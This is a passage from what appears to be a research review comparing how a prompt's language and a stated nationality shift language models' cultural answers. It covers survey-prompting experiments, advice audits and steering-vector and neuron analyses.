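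The results for choosing an action are more useful for comparing the two accounts. Most of the fall in confrontation appeared when the model only had to read the foreign language, not answer in it. This fits the persona account, in which the question's language is evidence about a person. It conflicts with a version of the data-composition account in which only the answer's language matters. But AlKhamissi and colleagues proposed that the prompt's language brings out what a model learned from text in that language, so a Korean question could affect an English answer under that version too.

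### Naming a nationality in a survey

Advice has no correct Korean version to compare with the model's answer. Surveys at least show what people in a country say. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, pairing each language with one country. Their main analysis compares three prompts, shown here for Turkey:

- In Turkish, an instruction to answer from the perspective of a human.
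- In Turkish, an instruction to answer from the perspective of a Turkish person.
- In English, an instruction to answer from the perspective of a Turkish person.

They also asked in each language without naming any perspective, but left those answers out of the main analysis because the models kept switching between answering as a person and answering as an AI. GPT-4 called leisure very important in some runs and not at all important in others, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. The choice of speaker clearly affected these answers, but language didn't determine which speaker the model used. Because the first prompt tells the model to be human, it doesn't show how an assistant would answer by default.

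Language and nationality had effects of similar size overall. An earlier version, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), reports the variation in average answers across the 11 countries, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. But on some questions, one prompt produced far more variation than the other.

| World Values Survey question | People | Language only | Nationality, in English |
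|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Sex before marriage is justifiable | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Abortion is justifiable | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Suicide is justifiable | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Importance of knowing about science in daily life | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Average of all the survey's questions | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

This pattern is stronger evidence against the persona account than a difference in average effect size would be. If a prompt in Arabic made a model answer as it does when told to answer as "an Egyptian person", the language and the nationality should affect the same questions. But naming a nationality affected answers about homosexuality almost three times as much as changing the language did, while changing the language had more than twice as much effect on answers about science.

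The translations may explain some of this, because the survey's versions are not perfectly equivalent. For example, the English question is about casual sex, the German one about sex with frequently changing partners, and the Arabic one about sex outside marriage. Such differences add variation when the language changes, but can't when every prompt is in English. When the researchers simply repeated each question, models were also least consistent on the science one.

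Translation errors can't easily explain why answers about homosexuality varied so little between languages. The models rated it as highly justifiable in most conditions. Post-training may have fixed that answer firmly enough that changing the language doesn't alter it, although an explicit instruction to answer as someone else does. If so, a prompt in Arabic might still imply an Arab speaker, but with post-training overriding that speaker's views on this topic. Supporters of the persona account who argue this would need to predict which topics post-training has fixed, perhaps by testing the model before post-training.

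Naming the nationality also brought the models' answers closer to people's. On individualism, the average correlation between the models' and people's scores across countries was 0.36 when the prompt only used the language and 0.78 when it named the nationality in English. On indulgence, Hofstede's term for how freely a society lets people satisfy their desires, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.66.

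When the prompt gave a nationality and was written in the matching language, the correlations were 0.59 for individualism and 0.35 for indulgence, both lower than with the nationality in English. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté conclude that, over the whole study, combining the two cues was no more effective than the English instruction. One would expect this if the nationality already supplied everything the language implies about the speaker, and the language added only translation errors and poorer comprehension.

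Liu, Kaneko and Chu found the opposite for China and Germany, where the language still improved the match even when the prompt named the country. Their models estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer, while the models here gave a single answer as one person. Language may help a model predict how opinions are spread within a country without helping it pick a typical opinion.

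### Being from Egypt, or advising someone who is

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* distinguishes between telling the model which country the user is from, telling it to answer as someone from that country, and asking it to predict what such a person would say. The paper used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco.

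In the table, the first number is the average distance between a model's answer and its original English answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is how much closer the prompt moved the model's answer to the answers of people in the country. A negative number means the model's answer moved further away.

| Prompt, in the country's language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
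|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.137 / −0.005 | 0.105 / −0.010 | 0.128 / 0.012 | 0.128 / −0.034 |
| "I am from Egypt" | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.169 / −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.216 / 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | 0.261 / 0.073 | 0.209 / 0.019 | 0.238 / 0.075 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

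For every model, the language alone moved answers the least from the English answer. The user's country moved them further, the persona further still, and the prediction furthest. On average across the four models, the language alone moved answers about 60 percent as far as the persona did. But it moved three of the four models slightly away from people's answers, while the persona moved all four closer.

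Because a distance can't be negative, random differences between two runs also count as movement, which can inflate the distances. But three of the 13 combinations are in English, where the question alone is the same as the baseline. If the averages include these three, they understate the effect of changing the language.

The prompts that named a country were always in the matching language, so the Egyptian persona was tested in Arabic but not in English. The study therefore shows that naming a country affects the answers beyond the effect of the language, but not whether the language still matters once a country is named. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's English prompts allow that comparison, though for a different set of models.

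In all 13 combinations, GPT-5.4 and Gemini came closer to people's answers when predicting what someone from the country would say than when answering as such a person. The models evidently had more information about these populations than they used in character. An assistant told to act Egyptian may answer as a mixture of the assistant and the Egyptian. So if a plain question in Arabic fails to produce Egyptian opinions, the model may still be able to predict those opinions, and it may still have inferred an Egyptian speaker.

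Even the predictions improved unevenly, most on religion and least on subjects such as trust in institutions and democracy. GPT-5.4 predicted that Indians would be more trusting than they are and failed to predict the high level of trust in China. For Britain, Canada and the United States, there was little room for improvement, and Qwen's predictions were further from people's answers than its original English answers were. The models seem to have learned the broad contrasts that people often write about, such as that between religious Egypt and secular Britain.

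### A user who says where they are from

The sentence "I am from India" in a prompt describes the user but not the speaker of the answer. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an audit published in April 2026, combined such statements with a change of language. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas, including whether to accept an arranged marriage and whether an eldest child should leave ageing parents to work abroad. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

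| Prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 4.23 |
| The country's language, no country stated | 3.94 |
| English, country stated | 3.71 |
| The country's language, country stated | 3.74 |

Stating a country in an English prompt made the models' advice more collectivist than changing the prompt's language did. The effect of stating the country, in Cohen's d (a difference divided by the standard deviation), was −0.546 for Claude, −0.613 for GPT-5.4 and −1.211 for Gemini, where negative values mean more collectivist advice. The effects of changing only the language were −0.388, −0.322 and −0.750, respectively. Changing the language as well as stating the country made almost no further difference on average.

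The estimates are rough because the English baseline without a country had only ten answers per model. The 95 percent interval for the country's effect on Claude runs from −1.35 to 0.13, so the country may have had no effect on Claude.

The raters also knew which country the user came from, which could have influenced their ratings. The Nigerian results help check this because the audit used English for Nigeria. Prompts that named no country were therefore identical for Nigeria and the United States, and only the country in the rater's instructions differed. The average ratings were 4.17 and 4.23. Naming Nigeria in the user's message lowered the average to 3.78, a much larger change, so at least in this case, the advice itself seems to have changed.

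The effect differed greatly between languages. Using Hindi without stating a country lowered the rating from 4.23 to 3.15, almost as far as stating India in English did (3.05). Chinese lowered it only to 3.95, while stating China lowered it to 3.50. German lowered it slightly, to 4.10, but stating Germany in English raised it to 4.40. With ten machine-translated dilemmas, it would be rash to explain each difference, but language and country clearly weren't interchangeable in every case.

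The cleanest comparison is between the two prompts that stated the country, one in English and one in the country's language. In the country's language, Claude's advice was 0.144 points more collectivist than in English (p = 0.017), while Gemini's was 0.139 points more individualist (p = 0.034). GPT-5.4's was 0.094 points more individualist, which could easily be chance (p = 0.097). The simplest correction for running three tests lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Claude's p-value is at that threshold and Gemini's is above it.

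If both differences are real, neither account explains them easily. Changing the language should have no effect once the user has said where they live, if language affects advice only by revealing that location. A Hindi message might still suggest a more traditional Indian than an English one does, which would explain Claude's shift but not Gemini's. The data-composition account has a similar problem, because both developers presumably trained on much of the same public text in these languages, and that text alone shouldn't move their models in opposite directions. Their post-training differs, which seems the most likely source of the opposite shifts.

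The audit suggests that Gemini associates these languages with more respect for personal autonomy, but that is only another way of describing the result.

Holding the user's country constant comes close to fixing the user's persona, because country is one of the main things the language might otherwise reveal. The model's own persona can still vary. Claude could recognise an Indian user in both languages and still answer as a more traditional adviser in Hindi. A remaining effect of language is therefore evidence that language does more than identify the user's country, but that effect could still come from a change in who is answering. Testing for such a change requires describing the person the model should answer as, which AlKhamissi and colleagues did with their Egyptian and American respondents.

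The audit also compares the advice with survey answers and concludes that the models are too individualist for every country except Japan. That comparison is unreliable. For example, the audit uses question 75 of the World Values Survey to measure attitudes to women's careers and question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce, but *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, which uses the same wave, lists them under trust in institutions and traditional authority, respectively. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the four prompts, which doesn't use the survey answers.

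### When Claude's position stays the same

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, March 2026) seems to contradict the audit. Pourdavood took 55 survey questions that countries disagree on most and rewrote each as a request for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do after a son comes out as gay. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each request once with no country named and then with the opening "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 countries. All the requests were in English.

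A second Claude call then rated each piece of advice on the original survey scale. A person independently rated 40 of the answers, and their ratings were nearly always within a point of Claude's.

The countries made almost no difference to Claude's positions. The average effects ranged from −0.174 standard deviations for Bangladesh to 0.089 for France, and none was statistically significant. In three quarters of the comparisons for which survey data was available, the estimated position didn't change. Of the 138 that did change, 83 moved towards the views of people in the country and 55 moved away. This slight tendency may be due to chance, because the same questions recur for several countries, so the changes are not independent.

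Pourdavood concludes that Claude adapts its framing, but not its position, to the user's country. The evidence that the position stays the same is much stronger than the evidence that the framing changes. The mix of direct advice, balanced advice and deference to the user's own values was largely the same for every country and depended far more on the topic. About 80 percent of the answers on gender and family gave direct advice, compared with 13 percent on moral questions such as abortion. Only 3.5 percent of all the answers deferred to the user's culture or personal values.

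The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. The audit's estimate of the effect of country on Claude was so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero. The studies also measured different things. Suppose Claude tells a parent in Sweden to support a gay son, and tells a parent in India to do the same but also to give the grandparents time to accept him. Both answers take the same position on homosexuality, but the second gives more weight to the family. The audit's raters might well call the second answer more collectivist, while Pourdavood's judge would give both the same score.

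Coarse scales make small changes still harder to detect. Some of the survey questions have only two or four answers, so slightly softer advice won't move from one answer to the next. When Claude answered the questions directly, it often chose the most extreme option. On 31 of 47 questions, its answer fell outside the range of the 90 countries' average answers.

The studies also differ in topic, wording and the version of Claude tested. Most of the audit's dilemmas set a person's wishes against those of a family or community, so a mention of the user's country bears directly on the conflict. Pourdavood's questions include military rule and income inequality. A tourist or an expatriate might write "I'm writing to you from Egypt", while "I am from Egypt" is stronger evidence of the user's background. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

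Pourdavood didn't change the language, and other results suggest that language may affect Claude in a way that a user's country does not. In the comparison with native-speaker personas, Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation half as often in the native-language condition as in English, the largest change in recommendations of any model in that study. However, this was a later version of Claude than the one Pourdavood tested, and it chose one of three labels, which is quite different from writing advice.

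Researchers could run the same experiment on Claude by putting Pourdavood's 55 requests to it in Arabic and Hindi as well as English, with and without the sentence about the user's country. If Claude's positions changed with the language but not with the sentence, a guess about where the user lives would be unlikely to explain the change. They would still have to find out whether the language had changed the speaker Claude answers as or had led it to draw on different training text.

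## Do language and cultural instructions act on the same internal representation?

If a question in Turkish makes a model answer as a Turkish speaker would, it should change some of the same things inside the model as the English instruction "Answer as someone from Turkey". Researchers can test this by comparing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Comparing answers isn't enough, because different internal computations can produce similar answers.

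### How steering vectors work

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand activations, which the next layer reads and adds to. To compute a steering vector, a researcher takes two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the same questions with and without the sentence "I live in Turkey". The vector at a given layer is the difference between the average activations:

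v = mean of h(x) with the sentence − mean of h(x) without it,

where h(x) is often the list of activations at the last token of prompt x. Whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, largely cancels out.

The researcher then tests the vector by adding it while the model processes a new prompt:

h′(x) = h(x) + αv,

where α sets the strength. If the model now gives Turkish answers to questions that don't mention Turkey, the vector contains something that the model uses. A good vector also works on questions that played no part in computing it, and works better than a random vector of the same length. Without such tests, it might only reflect a side effect of the extra sentence, such as a longer prompt.

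*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) uses the same method to compute a vector for a language from multiple-choice questions in English and their translations. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

If the persona account is right, the vector for Turkish and the vector for "Answer as someone from Turkey" should partly share a direction, because the language and the instruction both imply who is speaking. The data-composition account doesn't require any overlap. But overlap wouldn't prove the persona account, because Turkish text and the word "Turkey" might both activate the model's general associations with the country without the model representing a speaker.

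### When the language isn't enough

GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When the question specified Japan, it answered "green", the colour of most pumpkins there. The model could give the local answer, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured how common such failures are in seven models, using English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*.

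Each question had two options, one of them American. In some, a user asked which of two names, such as Sergey or Bill, was more likely to be theirs, or which of two cities they probably lived in. Others were about food, traditions or laws. The researchers compared English questions that began with a sentence like "I live in Russia" with translated questions in which the language was the only clue.

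The models usually chose the local option at least 10 percentage points more often when an English prompt stated the country than when a prompt in the local language did not. The average gap was smaller for larger models, falling from 35 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B to 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 for Llama 3.1 8B to 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali. Weak Bengali may explain part of it, since the two prompts differ in language as well as in whether they state the country.

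Putting a single local word such as "baklava" or "rickshaw" before the question greatly reduced the gap in every model and language. So a small cue could lead the models to choose the local answer, even though the language of the question often didn't.

Neither account predicts these failures, as with the Arab names that Naous and Xu studied. Supporters of the data-composition account might answer that English post-training overrides the Turkish text. Supporters of the persona account could answer that these questions are about the user, and that the assistant may have recognised the user as Turkish without changing its own character.

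A model that gives American answers in Turkish may still have learned the Turkish ones, so negative results like that of Durmus and colleagues call for caution.

### A vector that works across countries

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for the layers of Gemma 2 9B that produce local answers. They copied the last token's activations from a Russian question into the model while it processed the English version. The two versions used different answer labels, so the researchers could tell whether they had copied a particular label or a preference for the Russian option. That preference appeared between roughly layers 23 and 30. The effect was stronger in the same layers when the copied activations came from a question that named the country. Language and stated country seem to affect answers at the same stage of processing, though they could still act along different directions in the model's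 activations.

Next, the researchers computed one vector from stated countries and another from language alone. For questions in the four languages other than English, the model chose the local option 57 percent of the time with no vector, 64 percent with the language vector and 73 percent with the stated-country vector. The comparison favours the language vector, because the researchers computed it only from translated questions that had already produced a local answer and used the layer and strength that suited it best. Even so, it had less than half the effect of the stated-country vector. The researchers also compared the vectors' effects rather than their directions, and two unrelated vectors could both make "Sergey" more likely.

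In a further test, the researchers averaged the stated-country vectors for every country except the one matching the question's language. For questions in Turkish, for example, they averaged the vectors for Bangladesh, France, Russia and the United States. They gave the model five options, one from each country, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

| Language of the question | No vector | Average of the other countries' vectors | Own country's vector | Country stated in the prompt |
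|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| French | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russian | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkish | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| English (American answers) | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

None of the vectors in the Turkish average came from prompts about Turkey, yet adding the average raised the share of Turkish answers from 28.5 to 44.1 percent. The choice of country must therefore have come from the question being in Turkish. The vector itself seems to mean something like "answer for the place where the user lives".

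A simpler reading is that the vector just steers the model away from the American option. In an earlier two-option test, subtracting the average vector gave the best American results, which fits that reading. In the five-option test, however, adding it also increased American answers. A model that avoided the American option and chose evenly among the other four would be right 25 percent of the time. The French result is only slightly better than that, but the Bengali, Russian and Turkish results are much better.

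This is the best evidence so far that a prompt's language and a stated country act on a shared representation inside a model. Vectors from French and Bengali prompts make the answers to Turkish prompts more Turkish, which would be hard to explain if a Turkish prompt led directly to opinions and facts from Turkish text. The data-composition account could still be right if the vector makes the model rely more on what it learned in the language of the prompt. The result also concerns names, cities and customs associated with the user, rather than the values of the persona answering.

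The vectors can also be geographically imprecise. With the Turkish vector applied, Gemma chose the dabke when asked in English for a traditional dance, and correctly placed it in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. With the Bangladeshi vector, it chose Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India. If language evokes a persona through vectors like these, that persona may be only loosely Turkish or Bangladeshi.

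### Asking about China in Chinese

In the pumpkin example, naming the country made clear which one was meant. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage by naming the country in every question. They asked eight models about everyday life, such as the age at which children start preschool in the United States or China. Each country had 500 questions in each language tested, always English and the main local language.

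On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China when asked in Chinese rather than English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia when asked in Indonesian. On questions about Iran, they scored 0.95 points lower in Persian. The researchers attribute this drop to models such as Bloomz-7B that had little or no Persian training text.

The question already named China, so asking it in Chinese couldn't have helped by revealing the country. The researchers suggest that the training data explains the gain, but they had no access to that data and could not test this. A corpus might, for instance, describe Chinese preschools in more detail in Chinese than in English, which would be the data-composition account applied to facts. Some of the gain might instead come from the marking. The researchers compared short answers with lists of accepted ones, so an English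 answer could be marked wrong because it translated the name of a dish differently from the list.

To look for a cause inside the models, Ying and colleagues recorded which neurons were most active while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B answered. A neuron here is a single number within a layer that is larger for some inputs than others. They kept the top five in each layer and calculated

share = (neurons active in Chinese but not in English) / (neurons active in Chinese)

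for each question. Where a model did better in the local language, this share was generally higher for questions about the local culture than for questions about the United States. Spanish was an exception, perhaps, the researchers suggest, because it is so similar to English.

These neurons might store facts about China that the model retrieves only in Chinese, or they might respond to Chinese words with no close English equivalent. Switching them off and checking whether the advantage of Chinese disappears would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers switched off active neurons to choose their cutoff, but only for American questions in English.

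*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports neurons, mostly in the upper layers, that are tied to a culture and can be separated from those tied to its language. The persona account requires a separation like this, because a cultural instruction in English and a question in Turkish can evoke the same speaker only if the model's representation of that speaker doesn't depend on the language.

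As with the MAPLE questions, though, knowing about a culture is different from expressing its values. Better factual answers in Chinese make it plausible, but don't show, that Chinese also brings out Chinese values.

### The angle between the vectors

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, come closest to comparing the language and culture directions directly. They used a version of Gemma 3 12B they had trained on the same instructions and answers in seven languages. They derived the language vector, which pointed from the other languages towards English, from general-knowledge questions. They derived the culture vector from questions about everyday life, with and without the cultural context stated.

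The language and culture vectors were closely aligned in the shallower layers but nearly perpendicular in the deeper ones. The culture vector improved answers about local life most at layer 28 of 48, where the two were closest to perpendicular. The language vector improved general-knowledge answers most at layer 20.

At first sight, this is evidence against the persona account. If Turkish and "in Turkey" identify the same speaker, their directions should overlap where the cultural one has the most effect. But changing the language also changes the script, grammar and vocabulary, which can hide a shared part. Suppose a Turkish prompt moves the activations by 10 units in directions for grammar and vocabulary, and by 3 units in exactly the direction of "someone from Turkey". The cosine similarity is then

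3 / √(10² + 3²) = 0.29,

although the prompt contains the whole cultural shift.

The alignment in the shallower layers is hard to interpret too. The language vector pointed towards English, so the persona account predicts that it would point away from the culture vector. But a measure of how close two vectors are to perpendicular may not distinguish vectors that point away from each other from vectors that point the same way.

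When Han and colleagues added the vectors at a middle layer, the vector towards English lowered accuracy on questions about local life by 0.45 points, while the culture vector raised it by 1.22. The questions did not name the country, so the model had to infer it from the language. The persona account predicts these opposite effects, but they are small, and the experiment tested knowledge rather than values.

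### Character traits during pretraining

The persona account also depends on models learning to represent speakers' traits from ordinary text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining.

A model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, for example as someone who intends to cause harm. They had the model continue a text about what Alex would do if he found a neighbour's lost wallet. They used a second model to keep only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. The vector for evil was the difference between the average activations for a harmful Alex and a harmless one.

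The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining. The representations may have formed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherently. Some traits developed more slowly, and the humour vector had little effect even at the end. Vectors from early in pretraining could still change the finished assistant's behaviour, so post-training had not replaced the representations.

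The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet they steered the model towards the same traits. Two directions with low similarity can therefore have similar effects, which is another reason to be cautious when interpreting a low similarity between the directions for a language and a cultural instruction.

The main findings also held for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, where the vectors already worked in the earliest available version, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining. However, the vectors for evil taken from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the Apertus assistant. The study supports the claim that models learn reusable representations of character from text, but none of the four traits was cultural, and it doesn't show whether changing the language activates any of them.

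In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) asked whether the assistant's character is the same in every language. In each of 31 languages, they had Qwen3-32B answer 50 questions as itself and in 30 roles, such as a doctor, a soldier and an alien. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the assistant, which gave a direction from playing a role to being the assistant.

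The cosine similarity between each language's direction and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and averaged 0.743. Repeating the procedure gave a similarity of 0.969 between two English directions and 0.886 between two Swahili ones, so random variation explains little of the gap between English and Swahili.

The assistant's differences between languages mostly followed how much web text exists in each language, with a correlation of 0.774, rather than any obvious cultural pattern. The persona account allows for such differences, but the model may simply have learned the assistant's character less well in Swahili. It also played roles less convincingly in languages with little text, staying fully in character in 38 percent of answers, compared with 82 percent in the languages with the most text.

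Chinese was an exception, because its direction had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one despite its large share of the web. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese developer may have given the assistant an extra component in Chinese, such as following rules on politically sensitive topics. More generally, they propose that descriptions of AI systems in the training text, or the conversations used in post-training, differ between languages. They could not test either idea because they did not have the data. The direction also only separates the assistant from other characters, such as soldiers and aliens. It does not show whether the assistant's values differ between languages, for example whether it has different views on marriage in Swahili.

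### How to compare them on questions of value

No published study seems to have directly compared how a prompt's language and a stated nationality change a model's activations on value questions, but methods exist for measuring each separately. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) computes language vectors from parallel texts. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses Microsoft's Phi-4 to compute a vector for each country, contrasting "Answer as someone from [country]" plus a value from the World Values Survey with an instruction to answer as someone with the opposite values. Each country vector therefore mixes nationality with particular values. The paper also suggests that one fixed direction may not suit a target with six attributes.

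A direct comparison could work as follows:

1. Put several hundred value questions to a model in English and ten other languages, and compute a vector for each language.
2. Ask the English questions again with "Answer as someone from Turkey", and likewise for one country per language. From each country's average activations, subtract the average over all the countries, which removes the effect of being told to play a role.
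3. Estimate what changing the language does without any cultural content, for example by using arithmetic problems in Turkish and English, and remove that direction from the language vector.
4. Compare every language vector with every country vector.

The third step is necessary because language affects much more than culture. In *Double Trouble*, a second language shifted even the words for parts of the body. The fourth step removes the need to decide how high a similarity should be. If the persona account is right, the Turkish vector should resemble the one for Turkey more than the one for Korea, and the same pattern should hold for the other languages and their countries. If matching pairs are no more similar than mismatched ones, the language probably doesn't evoke the speaker that the instruction describes.

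Researchers would then need to test whether the shared direction affects the answers. While the model answers a question in Turkish, they could set its activations along the direction for "someone from Turkey" to their usual level in English. If Turkish changes the answers through this representation, the answers should move back towards the English ones. If they stay the same, Turkish must affect them in some other way.

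Another control would separate the effect of a Turkish persona from that of Turkey as a topic. The English questions could follow a sentence that mentions Turkey without identifying the speaker, such as a remark about the weather in Istanbul. If the Turkish language vector is as similar to the vector from this control as it is to the one for "Answer as someone from Turkey", then Turkish prompts may only activate the concept of the country. A vector for "I am from Turkey" would help show whether Turkish changes the model's representation of the user or of who is answering.
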